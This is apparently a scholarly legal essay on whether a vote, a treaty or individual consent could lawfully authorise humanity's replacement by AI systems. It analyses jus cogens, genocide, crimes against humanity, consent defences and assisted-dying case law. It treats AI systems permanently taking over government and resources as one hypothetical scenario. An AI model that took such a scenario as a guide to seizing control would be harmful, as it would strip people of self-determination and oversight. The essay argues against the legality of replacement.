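# Peremptory norms and whether consent could authorize humanity's replacement

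## Genocide, peremptory norms and the forms that consent could take

A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule of international law that States cannot set aside by agreement. States make most international law by consenting to it, and two States that dislike a rule can usually agree on a different one between themselves. The prohibition of genocide is one of the few peremptory norms. If humanity voted to let AI systems replace it, the prohibition would therefore bear on whether carrying out the vote was lawful.

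A small number of writers argue that people should make way for AI successors, but "replace" is too vague a word for legal analysis, which depends on who would do what to whom. Four test cases cover most of the possibilities. In replacement by killing, someone kills people so that AI systems can take their place. In imposed childlessness, people live out their lives, but a government or some other body prevents them from having children, and AI systems remain after the last generation dies. Voluntary childlessness ends the same way, except that everyone freely chooses to have no children. In transfer of control, AI systems permanently take over government and resources while people still exist, and nobody need die or stay childless. Voters could be asked to approve any of these as "replacement", but the law would treat them quite differently.

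### Genocide and crimes against humanity

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948. Under its Article II, genocide means any of five acts, when the person who commits the act intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. The five acts are:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
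- deliberately inflicting on the group conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction;
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group;
- forcibly transferring children of the group to another group.

The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), which helps the Court's judges apply the definitions, lists what a prosecutor must prove for each act. For genocide by killing, the accused must have killed at least one member of a protected group and intended to destroy that group. The killing must also have formed part of a manifest pattern of similar conduct, or have been capable of destroying the group by itself. The purpose behind the killing makes it genocide, so one victim can be enough.

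Genocide also does not require a death. The legal scholar Craig Martin makes this point in his primer *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (2026), arguing against the common habit of measuring every case by the Holocaust. This matters for replacement because the list of genocidal acts includes imposed childlessness as well as killing. The relevant act is *imposing* measures intended to prevent births, so voluntary childlessness is excluded as long as the choice really is free.

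Transferring control to AI systems is harder to classify as genocide. Courts have read "intent to destroy" narrowly, as an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically; an intent to dissolve its institutions or way of life is not enough. *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (Deen-Racsmány, 2026) traces this reading from the criminal tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between States. Deen-Racsmány notes that both sides accepted it when they argued a genocide case there in January 2026. On that reading, if AI systems took over every ministry and bank but left people otherwise unharmed, neither the systems nor the people who gave them control would have committed genocide.

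The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, separately defines crimes against humanity as listed acts that someone commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, knowing of the attack. The list includes murder, extermination (essentially mass killing, which can include starving people or denying them medicine) and enforced sterilization. An "attack" here is a course of conduct in which the listed acts occur many times, against any civilian population, under the policy of a State or an organization. It need not be military. A vote to replace humanity by killing would help to prove that there was such an attack, since officials who began carrying out the result would be acting on a declared policy.

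Genocide and crimes against humanity grew from different ideas about whom the law should protect. Martin recalls that Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word genocide, wanted to protect groups, while Hersch Lauterpacht built crimes against humanity around the individual victim. If the protected interest belongs to each person, it makes sense to ask whether that person can give it up. But if it belongs to a group, the agreement of even a great many members does not obviously count as the group's consent.

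Lawyers dispute whether humanity as a whole is a protected group. The Genocide Convention names four kinds of group, and the human species is none of them. One argument is that anyone who sets out to kill everyone also sets out to destroy every nation, race and religion. The reply is that the Convention requires intent to destroy a group "as such", and a person who kills Norwegians because they are human does not target them as Norwegians. The question of consent arises either way, because extermination is a crime against humanity whatever group the victims belong to. In 2018, for example, the Cambodian tribunal that tried the surviving Khmer Rouge leaders entered genocide convictions for the destruction of the Vietnamese and Cham minorities, but treated the mass killing of the Khmer majority as crimes against humanity, including extermination. Anyone who relies on humanity's consent to replacement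 by killing must therefore show that consent can also lift the prohibition of crimes against humanity, which is on the list of peremptory norms too.

### Where peremptory norms come from

The Austrian jurist Alfred Verdross gave the idea its modern form in his 1937 article *Forbidden Treaties in International Law*. He argued that international law must refuse effect to immoral treaties, just as national courts refuse to enforce immoral contracts. His test was whether a treaty would stop a State from performing the tasks that a civilized community expects of it, including keeping order, defending the country and caring for the bodily and spiritual welfare of its citizens. Verdross was not considering human extinction, but a treaty to do away with a State's citizens would clearly have failed his test.

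States wrote the idea of a peremptory norm into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969. Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when States conclude it. The article defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of States as a whole accepts and recognizes as a norm "from which no derogation is permitted", and which only a later norm of general international law with the same character can modify. Derogation means setting the rule aside between particular parties, for instance by treaty, while it stays in force for everybody else. Modification means changing the rule for everyone. Article 53 forbids derogation but allows modification in this one way, and much of the argument about consent depends on this distinction.

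The definition describes what a peremptory norm does and gives no hint as to which norms qualify. Italy once complained at the United Nations that it was tautological. The task of filling the gap fell to the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the General Assembly elects to codify international law. It took up the subject in 2015 under the South African lawyer Dire Tladi, and finished with 23 conclusions in the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022). The Commission repeated the definition from Article 53 and added that these norms protect fundamental values of the international community, apply universally and rank above other rules of international law. An annex lists eight of them:

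- the prohibition of aggression;
- the prohibition of genocide;
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity;
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law;
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid;
- the prohibition of slavery;
- the prohibition of torture;
- the right of self-determination.

Self-determination is the entry to watch for transfer of control. A people that AI systems permanently govern no longer determines its own political status, whether or not anyone has been harmed in body. (Whether a people may exercise the right by giving it away for good is another matter.)

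The Commission does not make law, and its conclusions are not a treaty. It recommended that the General Assembly take note of them, and in December 2022 the Assembly postponed the discussion to its next session, according to the Commission's online history of the topic (International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*). The same history shows that the Commission confined the list to norms it had called peremptory in earlier work. Marco Vöhringer's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021) criticizes this approach in an earlier draft. Under the Commission's own method, a norm becomes peremptory because States accept it as such, and the opinions of expert bodies are only a secondary aid. Yet the Commission compiled the list from its own opinions as an expert body, without testing the entries against what States had accepted. Vöhringer's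 main example was the entry on humanitarian law, which the Commission had based on statements by the International Court of Justice.

The criticism is fair, but it applies to some entries more than others. It hardly weakens the case for listing the prohibition of genocide, which the Court has plainly called peremptory more than once. It has a little more force against the prohibition of crimes against humanity. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights called that prohibition *jus cogens* in 2006, in a case against Chile, and the Commission did so again in the draft treaty on crimes against humanity that it completed in 2019. But states are still working towards a convention on these crimes, more than seventy years after they concluded the one on genocide. The formal evidence is therefore thinner, though none of this suggests that any government thinks a treaty could permit extermination.

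### How the Court came to call the prohibition peremptory

The International Court of Justice was slow to call the prohibition of genocide peremptory. In November 1950 the General Assembly asked it whether a State could join the Genocide Convention while rejecting parts of it. The Court's 1951 advisory opinion described genocide as "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups" and found that the principles behind the Convention bind even States that have never signed it. This already set the prohibition apart from ordinary treaty rules, which bind only the States that have agreed to them. But the opinion did not use the word "peremptory", and the Vienna Convention was not adopted until 1969.

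The International Court of Justice first called the prohibition of genocide a peremptory norm in 2006, in a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Rwanda. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation rejecting the clause that lets the Court hear disputes. Congo argued that no reservation could stand in the way of a peremptory norm. The Court agreed that the prohibition "assuredly" has that character, but dismissed the case because its jurisdiction always depends on the consent of the States before it. A State can therefore withhold consent to being sued for genocide, but its consent cannot make genocide lawful. Even if no court could hear a case against a plan to replace humanity, that would have no bearing on whether the plan was legal.

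Two judgments on the wars in the former Yugoslavia confirmed that the prohibition of genocide is a peremptory norm, and the International Law Commission cites both as authority for that status. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the Court held that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica and that Serbia had not committed it but had failed to prevent it. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), it dismissed both sides' claims because neither had proved an intent to destroy. The Court treated the norm's peremptory status as settled in both cases and concentrated on the facts.

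The International Court of Justice gave its most recent judgment on genocide, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), on 19 November 2026. The judges held by nine votes to six that Myanmar was responsible for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom its army attacked and drove out in 2016 and 2017. The Court had never before found that a State had committed genocide, as Human Rights Watch notes in *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). Tladi, by then a judge, voted with the majority. The dispute was about proof and intent, and two of the findings matter for the test cases.

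The Court found that Myanmar had imposed measures intended to prevent births among the Rohingya, in addition to killings and serious harm. It has therefore now held a State responsible for something that corresponds to imposed childlessness. However, it found those measures alongside mass killing, and a programme that only prevented births would be a new case.

The other concerns motive. Myanmar said that it had been fighting insurgents. According to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the Court answered that an intent to destroy a group can coexist with another aim, such as a military one, provided that the intent to destroy remains the only reasonable inference from the evidence. People who organized replacement by killing would no doubt say that they bore no one ill will and wanted only to make room for better minds. After this judgment,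 a further goal of that kind does not by itself disprove genocidal intent. The intent would be rather harder to deny in their case, because destroying the group would be the means to their goal.

The judgment's six dissenters thought that the majority had not excluded other reasonable explanations and had substituted general context for proof. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, warn that the Court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. This is a serious problem for a court that must classify atrocities correctly, but a much smaller one for the question of consent. The prohibitions of genocide and of crimes against humanity are both among the Commission's eight norms, and a defence of consent would have to defeat whichever applied.

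### States and individuals

The judgment establishes Myanmar's responsibility as a State and leaves open the criminal guilt of its commanders, as Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) explains. The word "guilty" in the headline of CNN's report (Regan, *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*) is therefore imprecise, because the court convicted no one. State responsibility is closer to civil liability. The State must stop the violation, give assurances that it will not repeat it, and make reparation. National courts or the International Criminal Court decide the criminal liability of individuals, who can go to prison.

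A plan to replace humanity would raise both kinds of liability. A minister on trial might argue that the victims had consented, which the judges would assess under criminal law, while a State before the International Court of Justice might argue that other States had consented. Consent between States often excuses conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, which is why foreign troops may enter a country at its government's invitation. Under the Commission's conclusions, however, neither consent nor any other excuse is available where a peremptory norm is at stake. The AI systems are neither States nor natural persons, and the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons. Responsibility would have to rest with the people and governments who built the systems, gave them their orders or let them proceed.

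Peremptory norms also create obligations *erga omnes*, duties that each State owes to the international community as a whole, so any State can invoke a breach. The Court ruled in 2022 that The Gambia could sue Myanmar even though it had suffered no injury of its own, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others comply. If a government agreed to the replacement of its own population, its consent would not settle the matter, because other States would still have a legal interest in it. Enforcement is less certain, and replacement could be unlawful without anybody stopping it. The Court's judgments bind the parties, but the Court cannot enforce them, and Regan notes that this is left to the Security Council.

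### Four kinds of consent

"Humanity agreed" could mean at least four things.

| Whose consent | What form it takes | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Each victim | A personal decision by everyone affected | Make the act lawful towards that person, as a defence to a crime or as a waiver of a right |
| A majority or a government | A referendum, or a decision by elected representatives | Give a mandate that also binds those who disagreed |
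| States by agreement | A treaty, or a decision of an international organization | Derogate from the peremptory norm |
| States as a whole | General acceptance of a new norm of the same rank | Modify the peremptory norm for everyone |

These forms of consent are easy to confuse, and arguments for replacement by consent tend to be persuasive because they confuse them. If 80 per cent of the world's adults voted yes, that would be a very large mandate, but not the consent of each victim, because a fifth of the voters would have refused and children would have had no vote. If every government signed a treaty, the signatures would show what governments want, but not that any particular person had agreed to die or to have no children.

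A worldwide referendum would not change the peremptory norm either, even if every voter said yes. Article 53 requires acceptance by the international community of *States* as a whole, and the International Law Commission adds that the positions of other actors may supply context but cannot form part of that acceptance. This seems odd, because the prohibition of genocide exists to protect human beings and the Commission says that it reflects the values of the whole international community, yet a unanimous vote by the people it protects could not directly alter it. Their governments would still have to act, and it would still be open to dispute whether those governments had modified the norm or only agreed, in very large numbers, to derogate from it.

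## Whether victims' consent is a defence in international criminal law

The strongest consent a plan to replace humanity could obtain is the personal agreement of every human being. If that would not make the plan lawful, supporters who had only won a vote could not rely on the victims' consent either. Whether unanimous agreement would make the plan lawful depends on the act, because in criminal law consent can be either a defence or part of the definition of a crime.

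*Defences to genocide* (Schabas, 2009) uses "defence" for any ground that prevents punishment even though the conduct meets every part of the crime's definition. For example, someone who kills an attacker in self-defence has killed intentionally but has a defence. Some other acts are crimes only if the other person did not consent. Lack of consent is then an element of the crime, so if the other person consented, there was no crime and no defence is needed.

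Thommen's *Consent*, an overview of Swiss law, gives everyday examples of consent that keeps an act outside the definition of a crime and consent that justifies an act within it. A person who picks an apple from a neighbour's tree with permission has not stolen it, because theft means taking something against the owner's will. On the traditional view, a surgeon who operates does cause bodily harm, but the patient's consent justifies it. Thommen thinks the distinction matters little in Swiss practice, since valid consent leads to acquittal either way.

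Whether absence of consent is an element of the crime matters more in international law than in domestic law. If it is, the prosecutor must prove it. Otherwise, the accused must find a rule that recognizes consent as a defence, and such a rule may not exist. The distinction also affects whether an honest mistake about consent excuses the accused. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is an excuse only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. An official who sincerely but wrongly believed that a woman had agreed to sterilization might therefore escape conviction, but one who wrongly believed that a man had agreed to die would not, because murder requires only that the killer meant to kill.

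### Article 31 and unlisted defences

Article 31(1) of the Rome Statute lists four grounds that exclude criminal responsibility: mental disease or defect, intoxication, self-defence, and duress. Other articles deal with mistakes, defendants under 18, people who abandon an attempted crime, and superior orders (which never excuse genocide or crimes against humanity). None of them mentions the victim's consent.

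Eser (2002), in *Individual Criminal Responsibility*, lists consent, military necessity and reprisals among the defences that the Statute leaves out. He calls consent a "perhaps doubtful" defence in a footnote and does not conclude that judges should accept it. He regrets that the drafters did not say outright that it was inappropriate for international crimes.

The Rome Statute does not list consent as a defence, but Article 31(3) allows the Court to consider unlisted grounds for excluding responsibility. Ambos, in *Other Grounds for Excluding Criminal Responsibility*, reports that the negotiators in Rome generally accepted the need for such a "window", since they could not foresee every defence that might become relevant. Under the Court's Rule 80, defence lawyers must give notice of an unlisted ground before the trial starts, and the judges decide whether the lawyers may raise it.

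A new ground must come from the sources of law in Article 21. The judges look first to the Statute, the *Elements of Crimes* and the Court's own rules, then to treaties and other international law. Failing those, they may draw general principles from national legal systems, as long as the result is consistent with the Statute and with international law. Wharton, in *Defences to Criminal Liability*, reproduces the draft text that went to the Rome conference in 1998. One bracketed option would have let the Court consider a ground recognized only in the State with the closest connection to the crime. Under that option, a government could have legalized consensual killing at home, and its officials might have pleaded the new law in The Hague. Article 21 still gives that State's law some weight, but a single State cannot create a defence by amending its own criminal code.

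*Genuine Consent to Sexual Violence Under International Criminal Law* (2007) notes that most States' national laws punish active killing even if the victim consented. In Switzerland it is an offence to kill a person who has seriously and insistently asked to die, and Thommen reasons that if such a request is not enough, mere consent cannot be either. Some countries allow doctors to assist a death under strict conditions, but an exception for individual patients does not establish a general principle that consent excuses killing. National law gives consent more weight for injuries short of death. Swiss and German law, for instance, both accept consent to minor bodily harm and to some serious operations, such as donating a kidney.

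The gravity of genocide is not enough reason for judges to reject a plea of consent, since a soldier charged with genocide can plead duress. Wharton recounts that in 1991 some members of the International Law Commission thought crimes against humanity were too grave for any defence, but Doudou Thiam, who was leading the Commission's work on the subject, rejected this view. The Commission's final draft of 1996 left courts to decide which defences to admit "in the light of the character of each crime". *Under pressure* (Moran, 2015) criticizes the Rome Statute for not restricting its listed defences when the crime is among the most serious, whereas national systems tend to restrict them. To reject the plea, judges would need a reason why consent in particular does not fit the crime of genocide.

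Schabas mentions such a reason only briefly, writing that consent of the victim is "of little interest" in relation to genocide because of the special nature of the crime. That remark and Eser's footnote show which way specialists lean, but neither is a full argument.

### Where the texts exclude consent

The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* expressly excludes consent as a defence to a few war crimes, including mutilating people in the power of an enemy and subjecting them to medical or scientific experiments. A footnote to both crimes reads: "Consent is not a defence to this crime." It also prohibits any medical procedure that the person's health does not require and that doctors would not perform, in similar circumstances, on free nationals of their own country.

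The rule derives from Article 11 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. Article 11 covers people in the power of an adverse party and others who have lost their liberty because of the conflict. It prohibits physical mutilation, medical or scientific experiments, and the removal of tissue or organs for transplantation, "even with their consent", unless the person's state of health calls for the procedure. The only donations it allows are blood for transfusion and skin for grafting, given voluntarily for therapeutic purposes. The drafters thus let consent make small, recoverable losses lawful, but not large ones.

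Under Article 8 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949), protected civilians may "in no circumstances" renounce the rights the Convention gives them, in part or in full. The drafters preferred an absolute rule to an inquiry into whether each person had chosen freely, because captors had pressed people into giving up their protected status during the Second World War and the drafters knew such pressure would be hard to prove afterwards. The same reasoning would apply to a government that collected millions of consent forms from people who depended on it for food, housing and medical care.

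However, Article 8 applies only in war and occupation, and mainly to civilians in the hands of a State other than their own. It would not cover a government that killed its own citizens in peacetime with their agreement. A defence lawyer could even argue that because the drafters excluded consent as a defence to mutilation and experiments, they must have meant to allow it for genocide, which has no such footnote.

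That argument is weak. The general introduction to the *Elements of Crimes* explains that the document usually does not specify grounds for excluding responsibility, so the lack of a footnote proves little. The document also defines a separate crime of mutilation in civil wars, without the footnote, and it would be strange if consent were a defence to one kind of mutilation but not the other. The drafters also wrote absence of consent into a crime's definition when they wanted to require it. Pillage, for example, is a crime only if the owner did not consent to the taking, while the definitions of murder and of genocide by killing contain no such words.

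Two trials bear more directly on the problem than any of the texts. At the Doctors' Trial in Nuremberg, which ended in 1947, several defendants said that the prisoners on whom they had experimented were volunteers. The American judges rejected this on the evidence. They also set out principles for lawful experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code, which make voluntary consent essential but not sufficient. Under the Code, doctors may not conduct an experiment they have reason to believe will kill or disable the subject, except perhaps where they are also subjects themselves. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting and enlisting children under 15. Some of the children had joined willingly, but the judges held that a child's consent was not a valid defence.

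Lubanga's case and the Nuremberg principle show that judges have rejected victims' consent as a defence to international crimes when someone has relied on it. However, Lubanga's case depended on the victims' age, and the Nuremberg principle concerns research.

### Acts that are crimes only without consent

The wording of the Genocide Convention's list of acts shows where consent matters. *Imposing* measures to prevent births and *forcibly* transferring children imply that someone overrode another person's will, whereas killing and causing harm do not. In its 1998 judgment against the mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu, the Rwanda tribunal included forced sterilization, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage among such imposed measures.

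Enforced sterilization, a separate crime against humanity, means depriving someone of the biological capacity to reproduce without medical justification and, as the definition expressly states, without their genuine consent. Consent obtained by deception does not count, and a person may be unable to give genuine consent because of age or another incapacity. The prosecutor must show that the victim did not genuinely consent. As an example of how to do so, the Case Matrix Network, which provides tools for prosecuting international crimes, cites evidence from the Doctors' Trial about a Polish Jew whom the Nazis forcibly exposed to X-rays at Birkenau and later castrated.

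In the *Elements of Crimes*, "forcibly" covers physical force, threats, detention, psychological oppression, abuse of power and taking advantage of a coercive environment. The pressure may also be on another person. If parents hand over a child because they fear for the rest of the family, the perpetrator cannot rely on their consent.

The same definition applies to deportation and forcible transfer of population, and courts have examined what counts as free agreement most fully in cases on these crimes. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in the Bosnian town of Foča, where Serb forces held mostly Muslim civilians. Some detainees left the prison in supposed exchanges, and the trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted him on that point because the men had wanted to go. In 2003 the Appeals Chamber reversed the acquittal. It reasoned that circumstances can deprive expressed consent of value,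 and that the men's eagerness to leave was not a genuine choice because they were being held unlawfully in brutal conditions.

The tribunal confirmed the test in 2006, in the appeal of Milomir Stakić, who had led the municipal authorities in Prijedor during the expulsion of its Muslims and Croats. Displacement is forced if the people concerned had no genuine choice, so the tribunal examines the alternatives open to them and not only what they said they wanted. A humanitarian organization's help does not by itself make the displacement lawful, and local leaders cannot make the choice for each person.

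Courts have argued most about consent in cases of sexual violence. The judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal at first excluded consent as a defence to sexual assault, then amended their Rule 96 so that the exclusion applied only if the victim had faced or feared violence, duress, detention or psychological oppression. In 2001, the judges who tried the Bosnian Serb soldier Dragoljub Kunarac held that absence of consent is an element of rape. They criticized the word "defence" in the tribunal's rule because it suggested that the accused had to prove consent. Kunarac said that one woman had approached him, but the judges found that another soldier had threatened to kill her unless she satisfied Kunarac, and they convicted him.

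In the appeal of the mayor Sylvestre Gacumbitsi, prosecutors at the Rwanda tribunal later argued that they should not have to prove absence of consent when they charged rape as genocide or as a crime against humanity. They compared rape to torture and enslavement, for which they did not have to prove it. The Appeals Chamber disagreed in 2006, but allowed judges to infer absence of consent from the surrounding circumstances, such as an ongoing campaign of genocide. The International Criminal Court defines rape differently, requiring the prosecutor to prove force, coercion, a coercive environment or the victim's incapacity. Its Rule 70 forbids judges to infer consent from silence or lack of resistance, or from anything victims said or did when coercion had undermined their ability to consent freely.

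In practice the two definitions often lead to the same result, because almost every international crime is committed in coercive circumstances. If officials had begun killing people who objected to replacement, a court could likewise infer that any consent from the remaining people was coerced.

In the Kunarac appeal, the judges held that lack of consent is not an element of enslavement, because the crime consists of exercising powers of ownership over a person. Consent could still be relevant as evidence of whether the accused had exercised such powers.

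### What consent changes in the test cases

| Act | Is absence of consent part of the definition? | Effect of the victim's free agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, as genocide, murder or extermination | No | No recognized defence |
| Causing serious bodily or mental harm, as genocide | No | No recognized defence, though agreed medical treatment would not ordinarily be genocide |
| Inflicting destructive conditions of life | No, though "inflicting" suggests something done to people | No recognized defence |
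| Imposing measures to prevent births | In effect, through the word "imposing" | No crime |
| Forcibly transferring children | In effect, through the word "forcibly" | Probably no crime, but agreement under pressure does not count |
| Enforced sterilization | Yes | No crime |
| Deportation or forcible transfer | In effect, through the "genuine choice" test | No crime |
| Rape | Yes at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals; the International Criminal Court requires coercion or incapacity instead | No crime |
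| Enslavement | No | Evidence only |
| Mutilation of, or experiments on, people in an enemy's power | No | Expressly no defence |
| Enlisting children under 15 | No | No defence |

If humanity were replaced by killing, signed consent from everybody would leave every element of the crime in place. The officials would have killed people intentionally and on an enormous scale, and the consent forms, like a vote, would be evidence of an organized policy. An attack in the legal sense consists of the listed acts, and murder is one of them whether or not the victim agreed. The officials' lawyers might reply that a programme with willing participants is not an "attack directed against" a civilian population, but that argument relies on the ordinary meaning of "attack".

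Universal consent is also impossible to obtain. Several of the conditions Thommen sets out for valid consent in Swiss law would not be met. The person must understand what the decision means, which excludes infants and some adults. Parents decide for young children but must act in the child's interests, so a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for himself but not for his child. A programme to replace humanity would therefore have no valid consent from young children. People may also withdraw consent at any time before the act, so a programme that lasted for months would have to release everyone who changed their mind.

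If people ended their own lives without help, there would be nobody to prosecute. It is less clear whether someone who organized the deaths and supplied the means would be criminally liable. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, "killed" is interchangeable with "caused death" and extermination may be indirect, so a court would have to decide whether the organizer or the dead person had caused the death.

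When the crime is imposed childlessness, consent protects the perpetrator only for acts against the people who gave it. One victim can be enough for the crime, as with genocide by killing. If nine people in ten accepted sterilization and the government forced it on the rest, the volunteers' consent would not excuse the forced sterilizations. A volunteer's consent would also not be genuine if officials had lied to obtain it, for example by saying that the operation was reversible.

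Compulsory contraception would be a harder case, because enforced sterilization does not include birth-control measures "which have a non-permanent effect in practice". But if a government forced yearly contraceptive injections on people until they were too old to have children, the effect in practice would be permanent, even if the government called each injection temporary. A court should therefore treat the programme as sterilization, although no tribunal appears to have ruled on the point. The exception would not help a government accused of genocide, because imposing even temporary birth control is enough if the government intends to destroy a protected group.

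Choosing not to have children falls outside all these crimes if the choice is free, but it is difficult to decide how much pressure makes it unfree. Thommen notes that under Swiss law a choice between two evils can still be valid, as when a sex offender accepts chemical castration to avoid indefinite detention. The Krnojelac appeal suggests a stricter standard, at least where the authorities have unlawfully created the worse alternative. A cash payment to adults without children would probably leave them a genuine choice, but refusing medical treatment to anyone who had a child would make the resulting fall in births involuntary.

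### Is consent never a defence?

International criminal law has not settled whether victims' consent is a defence. No tribunal seems to have decided a case in which victims of genocide had consented to their deaths, because such victims do not consent. Courts have also said little about defences in general. Wharton suggests that this is partly because prosecutors at international courts bring few cases and choose those with the strongest evidence, which tends to leave out defendants with a good defence.

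A defendant could also cite Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which requires judges to construe definitions of crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in the accused's favour. This would help someone charged with "imposing" measures on people who had half agreed to them. It would not help someone charged with killing, because "killing" is not ambiguous. Article 22 limits how broadly judges may interpret a crime but does not authorize them to create a defence. A defendant who had killed would have to rely on Article 31(3), and most national law rejects consent as a defence to killing.

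The usual reason for refusing the defence is that genocide has more than one victim. A General Assembly resolution of 1946 compared denying a group's right to exist with homicide, and the Rwanda tribunal said in its Akayesu judgment that the victim of genocide is the group itself and not only the individual. A person who agrees to die can therefore at most give up their own interest. The group's interest in surviving and other States' interest in preventing genocide would remain. Thommen describes a similar limit in Swiss law, where a farmer may do as she likes with her land but cannot consent to toxic waste being dumped on it, because the damage would also affect the public.

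This answer works well when only some members of a group consent, but it is less clearly sufficient when all of them do. Someone could then argue that the group has consented, since a group has no wishes apart from those of its members. But its members include children who cannot consent, and on Lemkin's view a nation or a religion is also something that one generation passes on to the next. Neither the Genocide Convention nor the Rome Statute contains a procedure for the living members to give up the group's protection. Lemkin's view depends on an account of what groups are, though, and a philosopher could dispute that account without misreading the Genocide Convention.

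The treatment of births shows another limit to the argument. The Convention prohibits measures to prevent births only when they are imposed, so members of a group remain free to have no children, even though a group can die out that way as surely as by violence. The drafters protected groups against people who set out to destroy them, not against every threat to their survival. The group's interest can therefore explain why consent does not excuse killing, without implying that anybody has a duty to keep the group going.

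If humanity is not a protected group and prosecutors have to charge extermination, the group argument is less useful, because crimes against humanity protect the individual. The interest of the international community still applies, and the *Elements of Crimes* describes these crimes as among the most serious that concern it. Its introduction to them also refers to conduct that is impermissible under international law "as recognized by the principal legal systems of the world". A defendant might argue that killing willing people is not such conduct. This argument would fail, like the plea under Article 31(3), because most of those legal systems punish killing even when the victim consents.

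## Whether a person can waive the protection of human rights

People can often waive the protection of human rights law. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up a full trial, and two companies that agree on arbitration give up a hearing in court. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member States of the Council of Europe, accepts such waivers if they are unequivocal, the person knew what they were giving up, and the waiver doesn't conflict with an important public interest. Supporters of replacement would have to show that an adult can similarly waive the right to life, and that eight billion such waivers would make it lawful to kill everyone.

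### Assisted dying

Courts have gone furthest towards letting people waive the protection of their lives in cases on assisted dying. The term covers assisted suicide, in which the person who wants to die takes the final step, and euthanasia, in which a doctor takes it at the person's request.

In 2015 the German parliament made it a crime to offer help with suicide as a professional service, punishable by up to three years in prison. Seriously ill people who wanted this help challenged the law, as did doctors, lawyers and the associations that had provided it. The *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* (2020), from Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, declared the law void. The judges held that personal autonomy and human dignity give everyone a right to a self-determined death, including the freedom to take their own life and to accept help from anyone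 willing to give it. A person need not be ill to have this right, and need not justify the decision. The judges reasoned that if the State protected only certain motives, it would be judging how people value their own lives.

This reasoning could help supporters of replacement. A healthy German adult who wanted to die to make room for AI systems would have an odd motive, but the State could not reject the decision for that reason.

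The state could, however, check that a decision to end one's life was free. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a decision is free only if the person can form a will without the influence of an acute psychological disorder, knows the relevant facts and the alternatives to suicide, is not under undue influence or pressure, and has reached a lasting and stable decision. Experts told the judges that 80 to 90 per cent of people who survive an unpremeditated suicide attempt later regard it as a mistake. Parliament may therefore require counselling, waiting periods and official approval of those who offer help, provided that people can still realistically act on a free decision. Nobody can be obliged to assist in a suicide.

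The European Court of Human Rights has left much more to governments, as its review of earlier cases in *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* (2024) shows. The first was brought by Diane Pretty, a British woman with advanced motor neurone disease who wanted an assurance that the authorities would not prosecute her husband if he helped her to die. In 2002 the Court held that the right to life does not include a right to die, and that Britain could ban all assistance to protect vulnerable people who might not be able to make an informed decision. The Court required no procedure for testing a patient's wishes, since the ban had no exceptions. It did note that the Director of Public Prosecutions had to approve any prosecution and that courts could impose light sentences.

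In *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011), the applicant had a serious bipolar disorder and wanted a lethal drug that was available in Switzerland only on prescription. The Court recognized that the right to respect for private life includes deciding how and when to die, for people who can decide freely and act on the decision. But it found that Switzerland had not violated that right by requiring a prescription. A State that makes assisted suicide available must have a procedure to establish that the decision reflects the person's free will, and the authorities must prevent a suicide if the person has not decided freely and with full understanding.

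In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), a son complained that the State had failed to protect the life of his mother, Godelieva de Troyer, who had suffered from depression for about forty years and died in 2012 under the Belgian euthanasia law. The Court held that a State may permit euthanasia without violating the right to life if the law regulates the steps beforehand, the doctors comply with it in the particular case, and there is a proper review afterwards. Belgium failed only on the review, because the board that examined the death was not independent and the criminal investigation took too long. BioEdge's *Belgium rebuked over euthanasia management by European Court of Human Rights* explains that the doctor whom de Troyer had asked for euthanasia was co-chair of the national euthanasia commission.

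Dániel Karsai was a Hungarian human rights lawyer with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which would eventually paralyse him but leave his mind intact. Hungary punishes anyone who assists a suicide, including by helping a Hungarian travel abroad for it. No one disputed that Karsai had full mental capacity and that his wish for an assisted death was genuine. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found no violation in 2024, mainly because most European States still prohibited assisted dying and the risks of abuse and error were for national authorities to assess. The judges thought that any system of assisted dying would need a robust legal framework that allowed for patients changing their minds as the disease progressed. The experts who gave evidence said that adequate palliative care had to come first. The Court also told States to keep their laws under review, since several had recently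 legalized some form of assistance.

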